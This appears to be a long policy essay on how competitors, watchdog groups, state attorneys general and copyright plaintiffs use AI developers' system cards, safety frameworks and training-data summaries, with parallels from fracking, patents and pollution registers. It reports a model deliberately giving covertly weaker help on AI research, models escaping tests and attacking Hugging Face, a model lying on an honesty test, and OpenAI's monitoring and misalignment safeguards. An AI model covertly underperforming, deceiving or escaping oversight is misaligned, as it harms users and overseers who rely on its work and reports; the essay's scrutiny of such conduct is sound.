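The leading companies then experimented less. Fetter and colleagues counted a well as experimental if its mixture was very different from those used before. NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019), which summarizes an earlier version of their study, reports that the share of experimental wells at the most productive companies fell from 15% to 5.7%. The decline was especially large among the companies that others copied most, as one would expect if copying had reduced the reward for experimenting,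 though experiments might have become rarer anyway as the industry matured.

Weaker drillers improved in the short term, but the companies most likely to discover better methods had less reason to look for them. Fetter and colleagues didn't estimate whether the industry gained or lost overall.

AI developers could face the same problem, but today's laws give their rivals much less useful information. Drillers had to list each chemical and its concentration, and other rules already required them to publish how much gas each well produced. A competitor could therefore compare a well's chemical mix with its output. AI developers publish many test scores, but the laws require only a general account of what went into the model.

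### Publishing patent applications earlier

Patents are a useful comparison with fracking because inventors keep exclusive rights to what they publish, while drillers relied on secrecy. A change in American patent law also let researchers measure what happens when rivals see an invention sooner.

Until 2000, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Rejected applications stayed secret. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 requires the office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000.

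The proposal was controversial, and 26 Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose it. Congress included two protections for inventors:

- Applicants who don't seek patents abroad can opt out of early publication. About 8% do so.
- Once the office grants a patent, the owner can claim reasonable royalties from anyone who used the invention after the application appeared, provided the claims have not changed substantially.

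#### Effects on later inventions

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 American patent applications filed between 1998 and 2003 with European applications for the same inventions. Since opening in 1977, the European Patent Office had published applications after 18 months, so the act changed the timing only for the American applications. A change in an invention's importance should affect both applications, so a change that appears only in the American one is probably due to the act.

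After the act, American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents in the ten years after publication. Later inventors also cited them 25% to 29% sooner. Some of the speedup is automatic, since inventors can't cite a document they can't see, but the total number of citations didn't have to rise.

Hegde and colleagues also found signs that inventors were duplicating less work. Very similar patents became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Inventors who learn early that someone else has had the same idea can drop it or change direction. Patents in related but more distant areas became more alike, which suggests that inventors were building on what they had read.

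The act didn't reduce research spending on average. Listed companies in fields with long delays before publication lost the most secrecy. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure to the change, equal to about 16 months of earlier publication, increased their research spending by 4%. This result comes from comparing companies rather than twin patents, so other differences between technologies could explain part of it.

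An average can also hide losses at individual companies. A company benefits from reading its rivals' patent applications and may suffer when they read its own. Research on the same act, summarised by the business school IESE (2026), found that some measures meant to help innovative companies had the opposite effect.

Legal protection may be the main reason these results differ from those in fracking. An inventor whose patent application becomes public can still demand royalties from copiers, but a driller who publishes a secret mixture cannot. AI developers are more like the drillers, because anyone who reads about an unpatented method in a system card may use it.

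#### Who benefits from earlier publication

Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, compared applications filed just before and just after the act took effect. They found that publishing an application a year earlier increased citations by 12%.

Baruffaldi and Simeth conclude that earlier disclosure mainly helps inventors who already follow a field and have the expertise to understand it. Citations remained about as geographically concentrated as before, and slightly more of them came from closely related technologies. Citations from patents filed by specialist patent attorney firms, which are skilled at searching the records, rose twice as much as other citations.

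The same would probably be true of AI documents, and the few companies with the expertise to train a comparable model are the developer's closest competitors.

Earlier publication can also help the company that discloses. In *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, Hegde and Luo (2018) studied licensing in the biomedical industry, where small companies often sell the right to develop their discoveries. After the act led to earlier publication, these companies signed licensing deals about ten months sooner on average. Potential buyers could read an official description of the invention instead of relying on what the seller told them. An AI developer may benefit similarly if business customers read its system card before choosing a model.

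### Patent mining

Companies also search patents systematically for commercial opportunities, a practice known as patent mining. A company looking for infringers starts with its own patents and checks whether competitors' products use the patented inventions. If it finds one that does, it can ask for a licence fee or sue.

A company looking for gaps in its competitors' patents studies their claims and develops something that falls outside them. The data company LexisNexis sells a service for monitoring competitors' patent applications. *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (2024) quotes its marketing, which suggests that a company could respond to a rival's patents by developing "similar, yet noninfringing technologies".

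The 1999 act let companies looking for gaps see their competitors' plans earlier. It also protected them from "submarine" patents, which surfaced after years of secrecy, when other companies had already built infringing products.

AI disclosures could help patent owners find infringers. Developers train models in their own data centres, so an outsider can rarely tell from the finished product which method a developer used. If the developer names the method in a system card, the owner of a patent on it has a reason to investigate. Developers can avoid this by describing their methods in general terms, as SB 53 allows.

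### What AI documents add to a rival's other sources

A disclosure harms its publisher only if rivals couldn't easily get the same information elsewhere. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that preceded SB 53, argues that developers can publish what competitors already know with little or no harm to their competitive position. AI developers learn about one another by testing products, hiring staff and reading research papers. They can also download and inspect open-weight models, whose parameters the developer has released.

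The table compares securities filings and patents with AI disclosures. No one has measured what rivals learn from AI disclosures, so the last column is a judgement based on what the laws require and what developers publish.

| Item | What rivals can learn from other sources | What the document probably adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on general ability tests | Nearly everything, by running the tests on the public model | Little beyond saved time |
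| Results of dangerous capability tests | Only part, because the public model refuses many requests | Evidence of what the model can do without its safeguards |
| Methods for testing safety | Much of it, from papers and outside evaluators | Worked examples that rivals can reuse |
| Safeguards | What the product blocks, but often not how | Sometimes the technique |
| Capability thresholds | Little from the product; some from former staff | The developer's priorities and conditions for release |
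| Sources of training data | Common public sources, from papers and from collecting web pages themselves | Names of some sources, but rarely the proportions or filtering |
| Architecture and computing power | A great deal about open-weight models; some from staff about closed ones | Very little, because the public documents need not cover them |

#### Training methods, data and cost

Public documents largely omit the information a competitor would most like to copy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclosed 100 items. Developers averaged 15% on the size, make-up and availability of training data, and 26% on computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on both. Google and OpenAI scored zero on basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture.

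These scores predate SB 53 and California's training data law, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish a model's architecture or the computing power used to train it.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that developers gain little by hiding a model's basic architecture and training method, because both are already widely known. It adds that most training data comes from public sources. The argument is convincing for the general design, which competitors can study in open-weight models. It is weaker for the details, such as how much of each kind of data a developer used, what it removed and which experiments failed. Two companies can collect the same web pages and train models of very different quality.

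Copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, as Wan and colleagues point out, so a developer's secrecy doesn't prove that its data is commercially valuable. They suggest a competitive motive for secrecy about computing power, since companies have invested so heavily in it that they may see it as a core advantage. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

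The general summaries that California's training data law requires may still help a rival a little. A list of sources might include a dataset the rival didn't know about, or show that a publisher is willing to sell a licence, in which case the rival could approach the same publisher. News reports already cover many of these deals, although IBM was the only developer in the index that disclosed its licensed sources.

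A few companies publish far more than the law requires. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final main training run. Competitors can use such figures to judge their own spending, as readers of annual reports seem to do. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value openness enough to offset the benefit rivals get from the information.

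Securities filings may eventually reveal more about some AI developers than AI laws do. In June 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Listed companies must publish audited accounts and material contracts, and they discuss their plans for capital spending. Companies such as Google's parent Alphabet already file these reports, but AI is only part of their business, so it is harder for outsiders to work out what they spend on a model.

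#### Staff and products

People who have worked on a model know the details that the documents omit, and experienced researchers often change jobs. Goldman notes that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, had recently joined Anthropic. California doesn't enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still prohibits them from taking confidential information, but they can use their general skill and experience.

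The product itself is another valuable source for rivals. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to acquire some of its abilities at a much lower cost. A system card might report that a model is good at mathematics, but a rival can use thousands of that model's worked solutions to help improve its own model's mathematics.

Developers are taking precautions against this risk. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests related to distillation and the development of advanced models. The outlet said that Anthropic built the limits to keep Chinese laboratories away from its most powerful public model.

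#### Safety tests and capability thresholds

Documents are more useful to a rival when safeguards hide what a product can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first general-purpose model with protections designed for "High" capability in cybersecurity. A competitor testing the public version might get mostly refusals. But the competitor can learn from the card that OpenAI treated the model as very capable, which gives it a reason to test its own models for the same skills. The card doesn't explain how to build a model with those skills.

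Rivals can also copy safety tests, and the public may benefit if they do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, covers the model's safeguards, honesty, effects on users' wellbeing and behaviour as an agent. A competitor that borrowed a good test of honesty would save some research costs, and its own model might become safer. Anthropic would lose some of its lead in safety research, but that would matter less to the public than losing its lead in weapons-related skills.

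Detail about how developers use AI in their own research would be more sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose key information about models they use in-house, and acknowledges that this could intensify the race between them. The paper calls that risk minimal because more transparency to regulators and other outsiders leads to better oversight. Better oversight is a reason to think the benefits are large, but it doesn't show that rivals would learn little. A company might hurry to catch up if it read that AI models were doing most of a competitor's research. The paper also suggests keeping public accounts general and redacting sensitive details, which would reduce the risk more directly. California avoids most of the problem by keeping developers' summaries of the risks from internal use confidential.

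### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

The clearest recent case of AI researchers using a system card against its publisher concerned the company's conduct rather than its technology. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page card. In one paragraph, the company disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help with work on advanced AI, such as building the systems used to train large models.

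Anthropic did not tell users when these limits applied, as it did for other restrictions on Fable 5, such as those on biology and cybersecurity. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage, which says that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic listed methods such as changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and making small changes to its parameters. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

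Researchers and developers objected within hours. According to Goldman, they included Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, and Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI. Howard complained that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible, but didn't say it would remove them.

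The card gave these readers information they would have struggled to get by testing the product. A user who received a poor answer could easily have assumed that the model had failed, and the limits affected so little traffic that few people would have had reason to investigate. SB 53 requires developers to state restrictions on a model's use but doesn't clearly require them to explain how they enforce those restrictions, so Anthropic might have been able to publish less without breaking the law.

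Competitors learned that Anthropic was treating their requests differently, but they learned little that would help them build a better model. Anthropic had a day of bad publicity and changed its policy, and researchers who use Fable 5 learned more about when they could rely on its answers.

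## How watchdog groups use safety frameworks and system cards

Critics of Claude Fable 5 objected to a practice that Anthropic had described in its system card. Watchdog groups more often look for safeguards that a company promised but didn't provide. Outsiders can sometimes find a broken promise by comparing a developer's safety framework with its system card, without access to the model or the company.

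The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them on a public dashboard called Watchtower, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the group's findings. A check of this kind has four steps:

1. Find a promise in the safety framework, usually a safeguard that the developer will adopt once a model reaches a capability threshold.
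2. Find the model's rating against that threshold in the system card.
3. Look for evidence that the developer adopted the safeguard.
4. If there is none, publish the gap and take it to journalists or the state Attorney General.

Comparing a company's safety framework with its system cards is easiest when the framework sets a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

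The comparison is harder when the developer publishes no card for the model. In February 2026 Google upgraded the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the upgrade, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The group suspects that the upgraded Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

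### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Most promises are less precise than xAI's, so a watchdog's case often depends on how to interpret a sentence. The best-known example concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026.

The promise comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of dangerous ability. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then protect the model against misuse before releasing it, and must also guard against misalignment, which means the model acting against its developer's intentions. The disputed entry requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when the company uses the model in-house on a large scale. Cybersecurity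 is the only area where a High rating brings the misalignment requirement, probably because a model that is good at hacking could get around the company's controls.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one of them, a set of simulated network attacks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

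OpenAI described its protections against misuse at length, including automated monitoring and identity checks for some users, but wrote much less about misalignment. The company was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, so the monitoring could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's internal assessment of whether its protections are sufficient.

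The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their published frameworks, by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation within a week of the release in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI had already addressed the objection in the system card, writing, "We recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

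The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's entry for High cybersecurity ability, in the column describing the risk. There, OpenAI explains that a model with both this ability and autonomy could evade its monitoring. The column listing the required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading is a plausible account of what the drafters intended, but it adds a condition to the written requirement.

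The framework's entry on long-range autonomy also counts against OpenAI's reading. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any area, so the cybersecurity requirement would add little if it also depended on autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

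OpenAI's defence also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the company admitted in the system card that it had no robust way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The published evidence was mixed:

- GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyberattacks.
- On its own simulated attacks, OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
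- The US government's AI testing centre found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis.
- Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model was much better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model can't do.

The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already had the world's best scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that a company that finds its rules unclear should rewrite them before releasing a model, which is hard to dispute. The framework lets OpenAI argue that a model is safe because it can't act autonomously, but as one of the arguments it can make in a Safeguards Report, so this doesn't clearly excuse the company from producing one.

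#### What California did

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Since then, there has been no public sign of a penalty or lawsuit over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

The allegation also assumed that the Preparedness Framework was legally binding. In May 2026 OpenAI named a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under California's SB 53. It said it would keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where that goes beyond the law. A watchdog that finds a breach of the Preparedness Framework today may therefore have found a broken promise that does not violate SB 53.

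### The dispute over the "Critical" threshold

Watchdogs turned to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework again in July 2026, after two of the company's models attacked Hugging Face during testing. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Critics asked whether either model had reached the framework's Critical level.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in two ways:

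- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked several critics whether the models had crossed the framework's Critical threshold. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" they had. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

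Johnston also pointed out a weakness in the critics' case. The models had exploited previously unknown flaws, but perhaps not the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. If so, they might not satisfy the words "all severity levels" in the first definition. The second definition has no severity test, but OpenAI's table of thresholds doesn't define a new attack or a well-defended target, so people who agree on the facts of the attack could still disagree about the rating.

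OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, was Critical, but said Astra had played no part in the attack. It gave no separate rating for the unreleased model that did take part.

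The assessment of Astra then tested OpenAI's promise to halt development. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls and continued the rest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also reported a two-week pause in one stage of training for models the company planned to release, and said that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Whether this amounts to halting development depends on whether the new controls meet a Critical standard, which the framework leaves OpenAI to write.

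The critics had a simpler argument about the lower threshold. In February OpenAI had said that misalignment safeguards were necessary when a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy. According to Nolan, the models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. OpenAI could reply that the framework requires them for large-scale internal deployment, whereas these models were being tested. That would fit the wording, but it would mean that the promise didn't cover the situation in which the danger arose.

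### Whether the pressure changed OpenAI's conduct

The February complaint had little visible effect. OpenAI had already said in the system card that it would clarify the framework, and six months later Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it.

OpenAI made larger changes in August. It extended automated monitoring to all training and evaluation runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must pause the activity unless they can establish that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. These measures resemble the protections that the Midas Project had found missing, but OpenAI attributed them to the Hugging Face attack and the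 growing abilities of its models. Nothing it published suggests that the complaint played a part.

The framework may have had more influence than the people trying to enforce it. OpenAI said evaluating Astra against the published threshold led it to tighten security and pause some work. A company might have done the same under a private policy, but a public threshold makes it more embarrassing to do nothing.

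Officials have responded more to the attack than to possible breaches of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states, not including California, demanded that OpenAI preserve documents and stop certain hacking tests. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), relied on news reports and the two companies' accounts of the attack, and didn't mention the framework.

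California opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). It sued in November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept strict control over its tests while missing signs that its agents had escaped. Like a watchdog, the state is comparing what a company said with what it did. But the evidence of what OpenAI did came from an attack that the victim discovered, and no reader could have found it in a system card.

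Campaign groups can't enforce SB 53 themselves, but they can use the unfair competition law. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with reported incidents.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said such rules might be necessary but would also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to afford them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

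### What happened when polluters had to publish

The Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of pollution in the United States, provides better evidence that publicity changes conduct. A 1986 law requires many factories to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency first published the figures in June 1989.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about a company's pollution if its figures were high. On the day the figures were published, companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in market value, compared with what general market movements would predict.

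Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, studied the 40 companies with the largest unexpected falls in share price when the emissions figures came out. These companies later cut their emissions by more than others in the same industries.

The result suggests, but doesn't prove, that bad publicity made polluters clean up. Investors didn't choose which companies to punish at random, and those companies may have had more emissions that were cheap to cut. Some of the reported improvement may also not have been real. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, found that large falls in reported air emissions didn't always match the readings from government monitors.

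Publicity is probably less effective with safety promises than with emissions counts. Factories report pounds of a named chemical, so anyone can rank companies and see whether a figure has fallen. AI developers define their own thresholds, so it is difficult to tell whether OpenAI's "High" is stricter than a rival's equivalent. A developer can also remove a gap between its promise and its conduct by changing the promise, whereas a factory can honestly improve its figures only by releasing less.

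Bad news in the register could lower a company's share price because investors were able to sell their shares the same day, but OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when the Midas Project made its allegation. Gallagher contrasts SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion at the time.

Customers may have more influence when a disclosure affects them directly, as with the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. But making those limits visible was easy, and delaying a major model would be much harder for a company.

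### Whether scrutiny punishes openness

The Midas Project built much of its case from OpenAI's own admissions. OpenAI had rated the model High on uncertain evidence, and had said that its monitoring fell short and that it couldn't reliably measure long-range autonomy. A company that had rated the same model just below High, or written nothing about internal use, would have been much harder to criticise.

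Some people who want closer scrutiny of system cards worry that it could discourage companies from publishing them. They argue that a poor card is better than none, because outsiders can at least find its errors. If critics attack a careless card more fiercely than a missing one, they hurt the most open companies and give the others a reason to publish less. Companies will probably also be more tempted to hide bad results as models become more dangerous, since a frank report could lead a government to intervene.

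Critics can reduce the problem by asking about competitors too. Someone who faults OpenAI's monitoring of internal use could ask whether Google and xAI have disclosed any such monitoring, and say so if they haven't. This would bring more criticism to companies that don't disclose, but journalists may still prefer a story about what one company admitted to a story about what another left out.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish something, but it doesn't stop them from making promises too vague to break. Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already done this. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, which sets risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's central commitment to pause development if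 it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

OpenAI's two frameworks differ in a similar way. The highest cybersecurity tier in the Frontier Governance Framework has almost the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework. But the governance framework's section on safeguards promises only that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, and omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to halt development. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory".

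These differences may have reasons other than fear of watchdogs. OpenAI says that its legal framework follows definitions in Californian and European law, which its own policy need not use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Firm promises can also distort a company's judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

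Gallagher argues that companies should no longer write their own standards. She says independent audits wouldn't be enough, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed a framework designed to be easy to follow. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and the SEC oversees it. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to set the best standards, and that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a compromise in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to work out the technical methods.

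Better standards would make promises easier to check, but companies could still aim to barely meet the standards. After Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's 50% limit on lying, the company released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

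## How copyright owners and shareholders use disclosures in court

The Midas Project could publicise OpenAI's alleged breach of its safety framework, but only California's Attorney General could sue for the penalty. Copyright owners and shareholders can bring their own claims for money. A company's published documents can help them start a lawsuit and win it.

A lawsuit in an American federal court begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and legal claims. The plaintiff usually can't demand the other side's emails and internal records until a later stage, called discovery. Before then, the judge can dismiss the case if the alleged facts don't amount to a plausible claim. An author who merely suspects that a developer trained a model on her book may never reach discovery, but a public document that names the source of the training data can give her the facts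 she needs to get that far.

A disclosure also puts the company's account of events on record. If a developer says it licensed all its training data, and discovery turns up emails about pirated books, the plaintiff can use the contradiction against it. In a shareholder lawsuit, the false statement may itself be the basis of the claim.

### The LLaMA paper and Kadrey v. Meta

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a set of language models, and described how it had built them in a research paper. No law required the company to say what data it had used. Five months later the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued. In Kadrey, Silverman and Golden's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the paper is the first link in a chain of public sources:

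1. A table in Meta's paper listed 85 gigabytes of training data under "Books". Meta explained that the books came from Project Gutenberg, an archive of works out of copyright, and from Books3, part of a public dataset called The Pile. It didn't describe what Books3 contained.
2. EleutherAI, the research organisation that assembled The Pile, had explained in a 2020 paper that Books3 came from a copy of Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated books.
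3. The person who compiled Books3 had confirmed that it held all of Bibliotik, or 196,640 books.
4. Anyone could download Books3, so it was possible to look for particular titles. The writers attached a list of their own books that were in it.

Without Meta's paper, the writers could have shown that their books were in Books3 but not that Meta had used it.

They also claimed that the LLaMA models, and everything the models wrote, were unlawful adaptations of their books, but the court dismissed those claims in November 2023. According to Skadden's *Court Grants Motion To Dismiss in Kadrey AI Training Data Case* (2023), the ruling left room to amend most of the claims but "all but shuts the door" on some of the theories. The claim that Meta had copied the books to train its models, which the LLaMA paper supported, went ahead.

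On 25 June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. By then thirteen authors were suing Meta. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a summary from a website that tracks AI copyright cases, he thought Meta's use of the books was so different from their original purpose that the authors needed strong proof of harm to the books' market to win. They had produced none. Meta's paper had helped them prove copying, but it contained no information about whether they had lost sales.

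The case continues because discovery revealed a fact missing from the paper, that Meta had downloaded books from pirate collections, known as shadow libraries, using BitTorrent. People who download a file with BitTorrent normally also upload parts of it to others, so the authors say that Meta distributed their books as well as copying them. In July 2025 Chhabria let that claim proceed. Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a running list of rulings, records that the authors later asked to appeal early against the fair use decision. Chhabria refused on 8 July 2026 because he preferred to send the question to the appeals court with related cases in a "tidy package". Jones Walker, a law firm, notes that no federal appeals court has yet decided whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use.

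Discovery has become far more intrusive than disclosure laws. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that on 11 September 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to hand over records of every command typed on the servers it used for its BitTorrent downloads. Meta argues that uploading was an inherent part of using BitTorrent. Publishers in three related cases tried to disprove this by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had configured their own BitTorrent software, but Hixson denied the request, saying the publishers' expert could test the software instead.

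An order of 19 October went further, requiring Meta to identify everyone who approved downloading the shadow libraries that contained the plaintiffs' works, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Meta must also say how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted on or about 13 July 2023, six days after the writers filed their complaint.

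#### The same route to Adobe

Authors have since used the same method against the software company Adobe. Its researchers reported training SlimLM, a series of small language models for phones and laptops, on the SlimPajama-627B dataset. SlimPajama is a cleaned copy of the RedPajama dataset, which contained Books3. Copyright owners filed class actions against Adobe in December 2025 and February 2026. In the second, *Kleiner v. Adobe* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that the data included his book *The Age of Heretics*, whose copyright he registered in 1995.

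Other people had documented what each intermediate dataset contained, so the datasets didn't hide the books. Leshchenko (2026), in *What Recent Dataset Suits Signal For AI Training Litigation*, sees a wider shift in complaints from abstract arguments about AI to where a dataset came from and what records exist to prove it.

### What the new summaries tell a copyright owner

When California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026, some lawyers expected it to produce evidence for lawsuits. The law firm Davis+Gilbert said mandatory disclosure would have "significant implications" for many of the lawsuits already pending against AI developers. Another firm, Mintz (2026), listed the effect on developers' copyright strategy among the law's main compliance problems.

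The summaries published so far are much less useful to a plaintiff than Meta's paper was. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok was trained on her drawings might find a dataset's source and when the developer collected it. The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

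Developers must also state whether their data includes material protected by copyright. For a large model the answer will nearly always be yes, because copyright automatically covers almost every recent book, article and photograph. That answer doesn't identify anyone whose work the developer used. An admission that the developer didn't buy or license a dataset could be more useful to a plaintiff, because it would undermine a claim that the copyright owner had given permission. The plaintiff would still need to show that her work was in the dataset.

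The name "Books3" was enough for the writers who sued Meta to search for their work, because it referred to a file that anyone could open. The phrase "public internet data" covers far more material but doesn't identify a dataset that authors can search.

The European Union's summaries should help some owners more, because a newspaper can look for its own web address among the listed sites. EU law generally allows companies to copy lawfully accessible text for data analysis unless the owner has reserved its rights, so a newspaper that had reserved them would have a reason to ask whether the developer complied. The list is less likely to help a novelist, since a pirated copy of her book wouldn't have come from her website.

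No copyright suit filed in 2026 is known to rely on a California or EU summary. Plaintiffs have had better material from research papers and earlier lawsuits. In *Cambronne v. Anthropic Amended Complaint* (2026), for example, authors allege that developers took their books from The Pile and the shadow libraries LibGen, Z-Library and Anna's Archive. The EU's summaries are also very new, and those for older models aren't due yet.

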